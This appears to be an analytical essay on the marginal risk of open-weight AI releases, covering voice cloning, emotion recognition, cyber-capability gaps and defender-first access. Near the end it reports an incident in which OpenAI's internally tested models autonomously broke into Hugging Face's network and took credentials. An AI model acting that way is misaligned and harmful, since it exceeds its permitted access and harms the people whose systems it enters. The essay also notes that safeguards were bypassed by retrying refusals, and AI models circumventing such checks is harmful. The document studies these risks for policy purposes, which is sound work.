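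Many competitors ask for much less. Consumer Reports examined six commercial services in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported what each service required. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, which the testers got around by playing an old recording from a computer. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which would be hard to fake without first cloning the voice with another service.

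OpenAI's consent sentence presumably has the same weakness. If a careless competitor will clone a voice from a video, someone could use the clone to generate a recording of the sentence. OpenAI also vets its customers, which adds an obstacle, but one company's safeguard can still depend on what other companies allow.

The norm OpenAI tried to establish has therefore spread only in part. Descript's check resembles OpenAI's, but many suppliers, including the four services with a tick box, did not follow the norm. New suppliers have also entered the market, including xAI, which offers cloning from a clip of up to two minutes. Both honest and dishonest developers who did not qualify for OpenAI's programme could go to these companies.

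### Microsoft publishes VibeVoice, then removes the code

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. It suits podcasts particularly well. If the user supplies a recording of someone along with the script, the model speaks the lines in that person's voice. Microsoft published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

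On 5 September Microsoft announced in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. Microsoft did not give examples or say how many cases it had found, so the misuse could have been fraud, political fakery, sexual impersonation or something milder.

Copies of Microsoft's VibeVoice remained available after Microsoft removed the original. A volunteer group, vibevoice-community (2025), says it made its backup on 4 September, after Microsoft's files had disappeared. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, the page for another copy, dates the removal to 5 September, a day after a volunteer had saved the largest model. On either account, the material was unavailable for no more than about a day. Microsoft's licence allowed the volunteers to share it.

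The volunteers then added code for fine-tuning, which Microsoft's release had lacked, so users can adapt the model to a new voice or language. Cloning is on by default. The largest model takes up 17.6 gigabytes, but AEmotion Studio's software compresses it while it runs so it needs only about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming graphics cards have. In August 2026 Hugging Face still hosted a copy of that model, adapted by Eric Bezzam to work with a popular software library.

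Microsoft took down the largest model and the program for generating speech, but it left the weights of a smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, online. They were still available for download in August 2026, and anyone could run the model with the volunteers' code. In July 2026, Hugging Face showed about 35,100 downloads for it, not counting copies elsewhere.

AEmotion Studio lists three safeguards in the release and claims that the weights contain them all: a spoken announcement that AI generated the audio, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests to help detect abuse. This cannot be true of the log, because a downloaded model can run without any connection to Microsoft. A user can cut out the spoken announcement with ordinary editing software. The watermark may be harder to remove, but it protects a victim only if somebody checks for it, which few people do during a phone call. Microsoft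 also described impersonation without recorded consent as outside the model's intended use. The MIT licence contains no such limit, so this statement had no more legal force than LAION's request not to use its emotion models for manipulation.

Microsoft changed its approach with its next speech generator, VibeVoice-Realtime, published in December 2025. The model comes with a fixed set of voices, stored in a format it can use directly. Microsoft (2025) said it had done this partly "to mitigate deepfake risks" and asked people who wanted other voices to contact its team. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft has not published the component that converts new recordings into that format.

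This seems to have worked, at least for a while. The volunteers who restored cloning to the older models list it as unsupported in this one. Someone may eventually build a replacement for the missing component, but that takes skill and effort, whereas copying a public file takes neither. The missing feature has not put users off either. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed 649,000 downloads for the real-time model, about 18 times as many as for the older one. (The real-time model is also smaller and faster, which may explain much of its popularity.)

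VibeVoice is the clearest of these tests because the same company tried both approaches. Removing files after publication achieved almost nothing, even though the company acted within two weeks. Leaving out one component before publication kept the hazardous function out of an otherwise open model for months. The developer of an emotion recogniser could similarly leave out particular scores, such as those for doubt or distress.

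### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its figures for 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all internet crime reported to the bureau that year.

Reported losses were much smaller for "distress" scams, the category closest to voice cloning, at just over $5 million in 2025. In these scams, a caller imitates a relative who has supposedly had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. But the FBI also describes fake voices in other kinds of fraud, shown here with the losses from complaints that mentioned AI.

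| Type of fraud | Losses where the victim mentioned AI | Share of all losses of this type | How criminals may use a fake voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% | A celebrity or executive seems to endorse the scheme |
| Business email | $30 million | 1.0% | A supposed manager phones to request a payment |
| Romance and trust, including distress scams | $19 million | 2.0% | A supposed relative or friend asks for help |
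| Employment | $13 million | 3.5% | A job applicant disguises their voice in an online interview |

None of these rows covers voice cloning alone. The FBI groups cloned voices with fake profiles, AI-written messages and synthetic video, so losses from cloning in the cases that people reported and linked to AI could be well above $5 million but are probably far below $893 million.

The real total is probably higher because, as PPC Land points out, the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only when the person filing it mentions AI. A grandfather who still believes he heard his grandson's voice will not mention AI. The count may also include some frauds that didn't use AI. A victim may mistake a good human impression for AI, or may mention AI because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading program.

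The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, reports that people lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The increase cannot show how much voice cloning contributed, because the total covers every kind of impersonation, including ordinary emails and calls from people who simply lie about who they are.

### Did fraudsters use open models or commercial services?

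No official figures show how much voice-cloning fraud involves open models. The FBI's account of AI in cybercrime names no products and does not separate downloaded models from hosted services. Claims that open models account for most of this fraud, or play no part in it, are therefore guesses.

VibeVoice was released in late August 2025, so it can account for little of the fraud in the FBI's figures for that year. Commercial voice-cloning services were available throughout, and several required users only to tick a box. The man who made the fake Biden recording, the best-known political case, later told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs. A fraudster in 2025 therefore had little need for an open model, which takes more technical skill to run, although using one would have left no customer account for the police to find.

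That last difference also distorts the evidence, because investigators can sometimes use a hosted service's records to trace a fake voice. Even if criminals used open models and hosted services equally, the solved cases would mostly involve hosted services.

Investigators could learn more by asking victims for recordings and testing the recordings for the watermarks that some suppliers add. A match would identify the supplier. A recording without a watermark could have come from an open model, a commercial service that doesn't add one, or a human impersonator.

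## How is the risk added by one release measured?

Researchers try to estimate the marginal risk of an open release by comparing what people do with the released model to what they would have done without it. Fraud totals cannot show how much harm the release causes, because much of the harm would have happened anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. Testers have measured parts of the comparison for hacking, but nobody seems to have done so for emotion recognition.

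### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison into a procedure, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst takes one type of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
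3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Estimate what the open model adds, given that misuse and those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

For example, an open language model may give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. But if anyone can find the same facts on the internet, the model adds little at step 4.

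Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies may still be right, but on their own they do not show that open models increased the risk. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let unskilled users make them of a particular person, and safeguards on these models are easy to get around. The researchers judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and there was no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this.

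That estimate dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By August 2026, Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. A low estimate of the risk from one year's models may therefore not hold for the next year's.

The result also depends on whether the analyst compares open release with the world as it is or with a hosted service that offers the same model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since its safeguards can fail too. They also say that their procedure cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits and covers only the kinds of misuse that people have already thought of.

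### A fraud ring that scores its callers

The same steps apply to an open emotion recogniser. Suppose a criminal group runs a fake bank helpline and wants to know which callers are frightened enough to move their savings. It has a few programmers and some rented computers, and it runs an open voice model on every call.

Fraud of this kind already works without emotion recognition, and a human fraudster can often hear fear in a voice unaided. The group could also pay a hosted service for emotion scores or download the models LAION has already published. Banks provide some defence by delaying unusual transfers or ringing customers back. A hosted service might provide more if its staff noticed the calls and closed the account.

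An invented example shows how to calculate the harm a release adds. Suppose 10,000 people ring the helpline, and the group robs 1,000 of them without emotion scores or 1,070 with them. Without the release, the group could still have rented the scores from a provider, so the release isn't responsible for all 70 extra victims. If the provider would have closed the account halfway through, the group would have robbed 1,035 people anyway, and the release adds 35 victims, or about 3%. If no provider would ever have noticed, the group would have robbed all 1,070 anyway, and the release adds no victims.

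A bank that stops a suspicious transfer protects its customer whether or not software picked the victim, so part of the defence against the added risk already exists. But callers cannot guard against scoring they don't know about. The figure of 1,070 is the most uncertain part of the estimate, because there is little evidence that knowing people's moods makes them easier to deceive. A group that automated its calls might gain more than one that employs human fraudsters, who already listen to every caller.

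### A partner who monitors someone at home

Suppose one person with a laptop records a partner's phone calls and scores them to find out who makes the partner happy. Controlling partners already read messages, track phones and demand explanations. Secret recording is illegal in many places, but the law helps only if the victim finds out and can safely complain.

A hosted service offers less protection here than against the fraud ring. A few recordings a week look like any small customer's traffic, and the provider cannot tell from the audio that one of the speakers never agreed to be scored. The controlling partner can therefore already get most of what the open model provides from a hosted service. But a downloaded copy leaves no account for the police to find, and someone could build it into a free app for anyone to use. The free app is probably the greater danger, since much of the added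 risk from open image models also came from making an old form of abuse possible for unskilled people.

The scores can do harm even when they are wrong. Inaccurate scores waste a fraud ring's time, but a jealous person may act on a high infatuation score from their partner's call to a colleague. Greater accuracy could reduce that harm.

The victim also has weaker defences, because someone who lives with the person recording them cannot get away as easily as a caller can hang up on a helpline. App stores could remove apps sold for spying on partners. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a similar approach to fake sexual images. They think it is generally too late to stop the image models from spreading, but feasible to crack down on versions tailored for abuse.

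So the fraud ring might harm more people, but the controlling partner's victim has less protection. A single risk rating for the recogniser would hide this difference. Kapoor and colleagues make the same objection to discussions of "cybersecurity risk", which often lump together threats that need separate analysis.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Measuring the risk that an open model adds requires knowing what closed models can already do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI found that the leading open-weight models perform about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

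AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts per task. The easiest tasks are suited to a technically trained person with little security experience, and the eight hardest typically need someone with at least ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best closed models four months earlier.

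The seven-month figure comes from a longer test, in which each model tried to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few test networks, and a model may get stuck because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

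CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, reached a similar result with its own tests. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking and matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability (CAISI, 2026).

These estimates go out of date quickly. AISI cautioned that future open models might not match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. A month later, Axios described GLM-5.3 as nearly as good at hacking as American models.

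The gap gives defenders who can use the best closed models a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. It also means that whatever a new open model can do, a closed model could usually do already. If marginal risk depended only on ability, most open releases would therefore add very little.

### Why equal capability can mean unequal risk

An attacker can use only as much of a model's ability as its safeguards allow. In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI tested models' safeguards with offensive hacking tasks and with biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model only a few months ahead in ability, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's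 Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

The finding applies only to SaferAI's tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. It also seemed harder to trick with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) than other Chinese open models. But a person who runs the model on their own machine can circumvent these safeguards. When another open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal just by trying again a few times.

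Suppose a hosted model and an open model can each complete 60 out of 100 attacks. If the hosted model's safeguards block 90% of those 60, an attacker can complete six with it, compared with all 60 using the open model with its safeguards removed. Real hosted models sometimes block less than this. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a hosted model can still block a jailbreak once it knows about it.

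Price can widen the difference. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated the cost at $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model.

People who download a model can also make it more dangerous by training it for a harmful purpose. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers try this before release and judge the model by the most dangerous version they can produce. They point out that most users don't need the skill to do this, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the altered model.

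Emotion recognition shows even more clearly that risk depends on more than ability. LAION's voice model only matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its release added hardly any accuracy to what people could already rent. Most of its marginal risk came from the loss of a hosted service's controls, which might stop the fraud ring but probably not the controlling partner.

### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases one at a time, given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each seems acceptable. Suppose developers publish ten emotion recognisers in succession, and each raises misuse by 3%. Because the increases compound, misuse would rise by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), and after 24 such releases it would have doubled.

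Whether anyone notices depends on the baseline, which is the situation an analyst compares each release with.

| Release | Misuse afterwards (start = 100) | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 103.0 | 3% | 3% |
| 2nd | 106.1 | 3% | 6% |
| 5th | 115.9 | 3% | 16% |
| 10th | 134.4 | 3% | 34% |

A regulator might permit any release that raises misuse by less than 5%. If ten successive releases each raise it by just under 5%, a regulator that compares each one with the situation just before it will approve all ten, because the baseline rises every time. If the regulator instead keeps the situation before the first release as its baseline, it will reject the second, because the first two together raise misuse by more than 5%.

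*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same choice for language models. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

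A rising baseline also lets a developer split one unacceptable step into several acceptable ones. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this complaint and gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% to the risk every month. Together they would add about 10% a month, which would more than triple the risk within a year.

Some companies' safety policies allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain why this can raise the total risk even when the new model is no more capable than the competitor's. Some harms grow with the number of users, and people can combine two models, such as an emotion recogniser and a voice cloner, to do harmful things that neither could do alone. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company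 relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### The reply to the objection

Defenders of the marginal approach can answer that refusing the tenth release does not undo the first nine. Misuse would still be 30% above its original level, rather than 34%, and everyone with a good use for the tenth recogniser would go without it. A developer deciding about one model therefore has good reason to ask what that model adds.

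This answer is convincing for a single developer but not for a government, whose rule applies to all ten releases. The government is choosing between a rise of 34% and a much smaller one, so it needs the fixed baseline as well.

It may also be too pessimistic to assume that every release adds 3%. A fraud ring that already has a good recogniser gains little from another one like it. A reader of the blog post made a similar point about AI catastrophe, using deliberately bleak odds: two reckless developers created an 86.4% chance of disaster, and a third raised it only to 89.3%. Likewise, the tenth recogniser would add little unless it were more accurate, cheaper or easier to use than the others. If so, most of the harm comes from the early releases, which is a reason to be strictest when a capability is new.

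Open models can also strengthen defences. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders who hold the weights can respond faster and build protections suited to their own systems. If better defences cut misuse by 2% after every release, ten releases would raise misuse by about 10% instead of 34%. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The defensive argument is weaker still for emotion recognition, which does little to protect the people it scores.

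Developers could report the increase over both baselines with almost no extra work. Tse and colleagues also want them to review periodically whether the release threshold should change as open models become more capable. But no single developer can see total misuse or control what others publish, so a government or an industry body would have to track the total.

### What remains unmeasured for emotion recognition

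AISI warns against generalising from its hacking results to other abilities. There seems to be no comparable estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in manipulation. Kapoor and colleagues covered disinformation and voice-cloning scams, but not emotion recognition. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of open and closed models, and LAION compared their accuracy at recognising emotion. Both comparisons measure ability, so they do not show how many more people fraudsters or controlling partners harm once a model is public.

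To estimate that, an analyst would need to know how many people use published recognisers against others, how much more harm they do with the scores than without them, and how many of them a hosted service would have stopped. The last of these is probably the easiest to find out. With the providers' agreement, researchers could open test accounts at several emotion-recognition services and send in thousands of acted calls in the pattern a fraud ring would produce. They could then count how many accounts the providers' ordinary checks caught, and how quickly. If the checks caught none, keeping the weights private would do little to stop such a ring.

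## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Keeping a model's weights private delays only people who cannot get a similar capability another way. A well-funded fraud ring might steal the weights, rent access through a middleman, or wait for a foreign company to publish an equivalent. An independent developer, or a volunteer who maintains security software, may have none of these options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of social welfare in which withholding can delay defenders longer than it delays the attackers the developer was worried about. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish, because a release also reaches people who would otherwise never have had the capability.

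### Four policies and three groups

Commey starts with a laboratory that has already trained a dual-use model and can choose among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the laboratory keeps the weights and offers the model as a hosted service or to approved users.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model now, and the laboratory publishes the weights after a set time.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with safeguards on by default.
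- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards.

The policies affect three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model, and can remove the safeguards if the laboratory releases it. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who use the model to protect themselves and others.

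Commey calculates a policy's welfare as its benefits over time, minus its harms over time, minus a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. The benefits include privacy, competition and independence from a supplier, so the calculation accounts for the fairness argument as well as for security.

### What a release adds to each group

If the laboratory withholds its model, each group finds an adequate substitute, meaning one good enough for the task in question, at some rate λ (lambda). A rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months, and a rate of 0.1 per year means ten years. Rates for separate routes add up, so a group with a rate of 0.5 per year for theft and 0.5 for a rival's release has a total rate of 1 per year.

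Divide a period of *t* years into *n* short intervals. In each one, a group without a substitute has a probability of λ*t*/*n* of finding one. The probability that it finds nothing in any of them is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ*t*) as the intervals get shorter. An immediate release would give the group access for certain, so it raises the probability of access at time *t* from 1 − e^(−λ*t*) to 1. If the capability has usefulness *q* to the group, the release adds

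*q* · e^(−λ*t*)

In words, this is the usefulness of the capability multiplied by the probability that the group would still have been without it.

The rates in the following table are invented for illustration, and *q* is 1 for everyone.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release, at 1 year | Added by release, at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded abuser | 2 | 6 months | 0.14 | 0.002 |
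| Independent developer | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Petty abuser | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.90 | 0.74 |

After one year, the independent developer has gained more than four times as much from the release as the well-funded abuser. These figures support the argument that serious criminals will get the technology anyway. But the petty abuser gains the most, and still gains a lot after three years.

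Whether the release does more good than harm depends on what each group does with the capability. Suppose one unit of capability does as much harm when either abuser uses it as it does good when the developer uses it. The release then adds 1.04 units of harm and 0.61 units of good, so each unit the developer gains would have to do about 1.7 times as much good as assumed to offset the harm. Real groups also differ in size, and a petty abuser may do less damage than a professional one.

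Commey gives two examples in which adversaries gain more than defenders from a release. In the first, defenders find substitutes quickly (at a rate of 1.5) and adversaries slowly (0.2), so after a year adversaries have gained 0.82 from the release and defenders 0.22. In the second, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders (2 against 0.5), but the capability is five times as useful to them, so adversaries gain 0.68 and defenders 0.61.

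The formula assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which is often false. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, honest developers and criminals could download it at the same time. Commey acknowledges that the calculation leaves out such shared events. Where rival open models are the main substitutes, the groups' rates may be closer than those in the table, though the groups still differ in hardware and skill. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips to run Kimi K3, which puts the model out of reach for most small developers even though the weights are free.

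### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window is a staged release meant to let defenders protect themselves before attackers catch up. Access to the model doesn't protect defenders until they have used it to find flaws, fixed them and installed the fixes, so the window works only if they finish these steps in time.

Let μ (mu) be the rate at which the selected defenders put their protection in place, λ the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ (tau) the length of the window in years. The probability that the defenders finish before both the adversaries' success and the public release is

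μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the defenders' chance of beating the adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side succeeds before the window closes.

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year. The defenders succeed 11% of the time, and even an endless window would leave their chance at about 11%. If they could also finish in three months on average, they would succeed half the time with the same one-year window. A laboratory should therefore put more effort into helping defenders install fixes than into lengthening the delay.

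The formula covers one typical defender and assumes that the fixes work and that no selected defender leaks the model. A real programme would also have to reach enough of the people at risk.

### 2,048 sets of assumptions

To compare the four policies, Commey needed values for thirteen inputs, including both sides' speed, the amount of petty misuse and how much safeguards deter. Nobody has measured most of these, so Commey set a plausible range for each input, spread 2,048 combinations evenly across the ranges, and calculated which policy had the highest welfare in each combination. A second set of calculations used wider ranges.

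| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best, main ranges | Share where it is best, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In the first row, safeguarded open weights are the best policy in 43.6% of combinations, but this is not the probability that they are best. The calculation counts every combination equally, however unlikely it is, and the shares depend on where the ranges begin and end. Controlled access is best almost as often as safeguarded open weights with the wider ranges, but in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ones.

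The shares are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when petty misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes has a weaker effect, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The ordinary benefits of openness matter more than that speed does, since raising them from the lowest quarter to the highest cuts the share from 31.5% to 6.5%. Even in a calculation built around delay, then, the answer depends at least as much on how many petty abusers a release would equip and how much everyone else would benefit as it does on the delay itself.

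Safeguarded open weights do well even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, because the safeguards still deter some casual users. In Commey's starting example, they deter 62% of petty misuse and make defenders 13% less effective, so the benefit outweighs the loss. If they deterred very little misuse or often blocked legitimate work, publishing the weights without them would be better.

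Some of the assumptions favour openness. In the main calculations, open weights always bring larger ordinary benefits than controlled access, and only the size of the advantage varies. Commey calls this fixed order the most consequential structural assumption. A reader who doubts that open weights bring larger benefits has reason to rely less on the first row of the table.

### Claude Mythos Preview

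In April 2026 Anthropic tried giving defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

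In Commey's terms this was controlled access, because Anthropic set no date for publishing the weights and did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But it had the same purpose as a defender-first window. The deadline depended on other companies, any of which might release a similar model. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many would have one within six to twelve months.

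The defenders found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. The update doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners fixed.

Fixes came slowly for the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 97, or 6% (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). These figures include flaws found by other Claude models, and some of the reports may be false alarms. A fix counts once the maintainers release it, even if few users have installed it.

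Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, though that average presumably covers only flaws that somebody has fixed. The result of Commey's formula depends heavily on this figure. If adversaries need six months on average and the window never closes, defenders who need two weeks win 93% of the time. Defenders who need a year, counting the wait for a busy volunteer and for users to install the fix, win only a third of the time.

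Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Business customers using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. Wider access to a model helps most when it reaches people who can fix the flaws they find. If wider access only produces more reports for the same few volunteer maintainers, it may slow them down.

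Most of the evidence is Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders have found problems with them. Garrity (2026), whose company VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, checked them after nearly five months in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's summary gave 421 fixes, but its detailed list showed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% of them as serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was more sceptical in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He disputed that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but until it publishes them nobody else can check how much safer the software has become.

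The programme also reached few of those who needed it. The June expansion added about 150 organisations, for a total of roughly 200, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The programme protected more people than the number of partners suggests, because many partners make software that millions of people use. But small organisations that run their own systems still had to wait. In October Anthropic widened access again, with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

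It is unclear whether adversaries found a substitute in the meantime. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for open models may not apply to a model as far ahead as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a later British and American test, Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model at offensive hacking but well behind the leading American ones. It also did not refuse to help with attacks. Such tests cannot rule out that a government or criminal group had already stolen or built something better.

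### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, staff at the model-sharing site Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network and taken credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they responded.

A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts first flagged the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the staff sent records of the attack to frontier models through commercial services. The records contained real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They say this took hours instead of days and kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company's systems.

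Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which it was testing internally with reduced safeguards. It confirmed that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun reconstructing it with open models, before the two companies made contact. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

Some press reports give GLM-5.2 a larger role than either company's account supports. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack. The headline of Wei's opinion piece, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (2026), credits it with stopping the attack, though the article itself describes analysis and support. Hugging Face does not name the models in its monitoring system and mentions GLM-5.2 only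 for the analysis. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) matches Hugging Face's account.

Hugging Face's experience is still good evidence that open weights can help a defender when hosted services refuse. The company could pay for any commercial model, but the ones it tried were effectively unavailable for this task. It had a substitute because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 the month before.

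The case is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier in hacking ability, but it was good enough to read the records. An open model can therefore be an adequate substitute in one defensive task without being able to do everything Mythos Preview can. Hugging Face also had the machines and staff to run GLM-5.2, and a small hospital probably would not.

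Commey points out that nobody compared GLM-5.2 with a hosted model on the same records or measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate requests. A provider could also have offered identified emergency teams a mode with fewer safeguards, which would have solved the problem without publishing anything. Hugging Face recommends that defenders keep a tested model ready on their own machines, but adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted services.

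Withholding did not prevent this intrusion, since one of the OpenAI models involved was an internal prototype that the company had never released. The accounts do not show that publishing the weights would have prevented it either. Commey's four policies cover what a laboratory allows outsiders to do with a model, but here the danger came from the laboratory's own test.

### Who would defend people against manipulation?

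A defender who fixes a software flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, but people can't install a fix for the fear or loneliness that emotional manipulation exploits. Commey notes that the distinction between having a capability and deploying protection is clearer in cybersecurity than in most fields. With emotion recognition, it is hard even to say who the defenders are.

Withholding an emotion recogniser might delay banks, which could score customers' voices and hold a transfer when the caller sounds frightened. But a bank can rent a recogniser, and other signs of fraud may be more reliable. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic does not mention emotion scores in its account of the case.

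Researchers and consumer agencies could build a copy of the manipulative sales tool and measure how much it influences people. They would need good access to the model, perhaps including the weights. These groups are few enough that a laboratory could give them this access under an agreement, if it is willing to include its critics.

The people who receive the calls would gain most from a program that warned them when a caller was exploiting their mood. To protect their privacy, it would have to run on their own phones, which is a real reason to publish weights. But much of the pressure is in the caller's words, so a language model might detect it better than an emotion recogniser.

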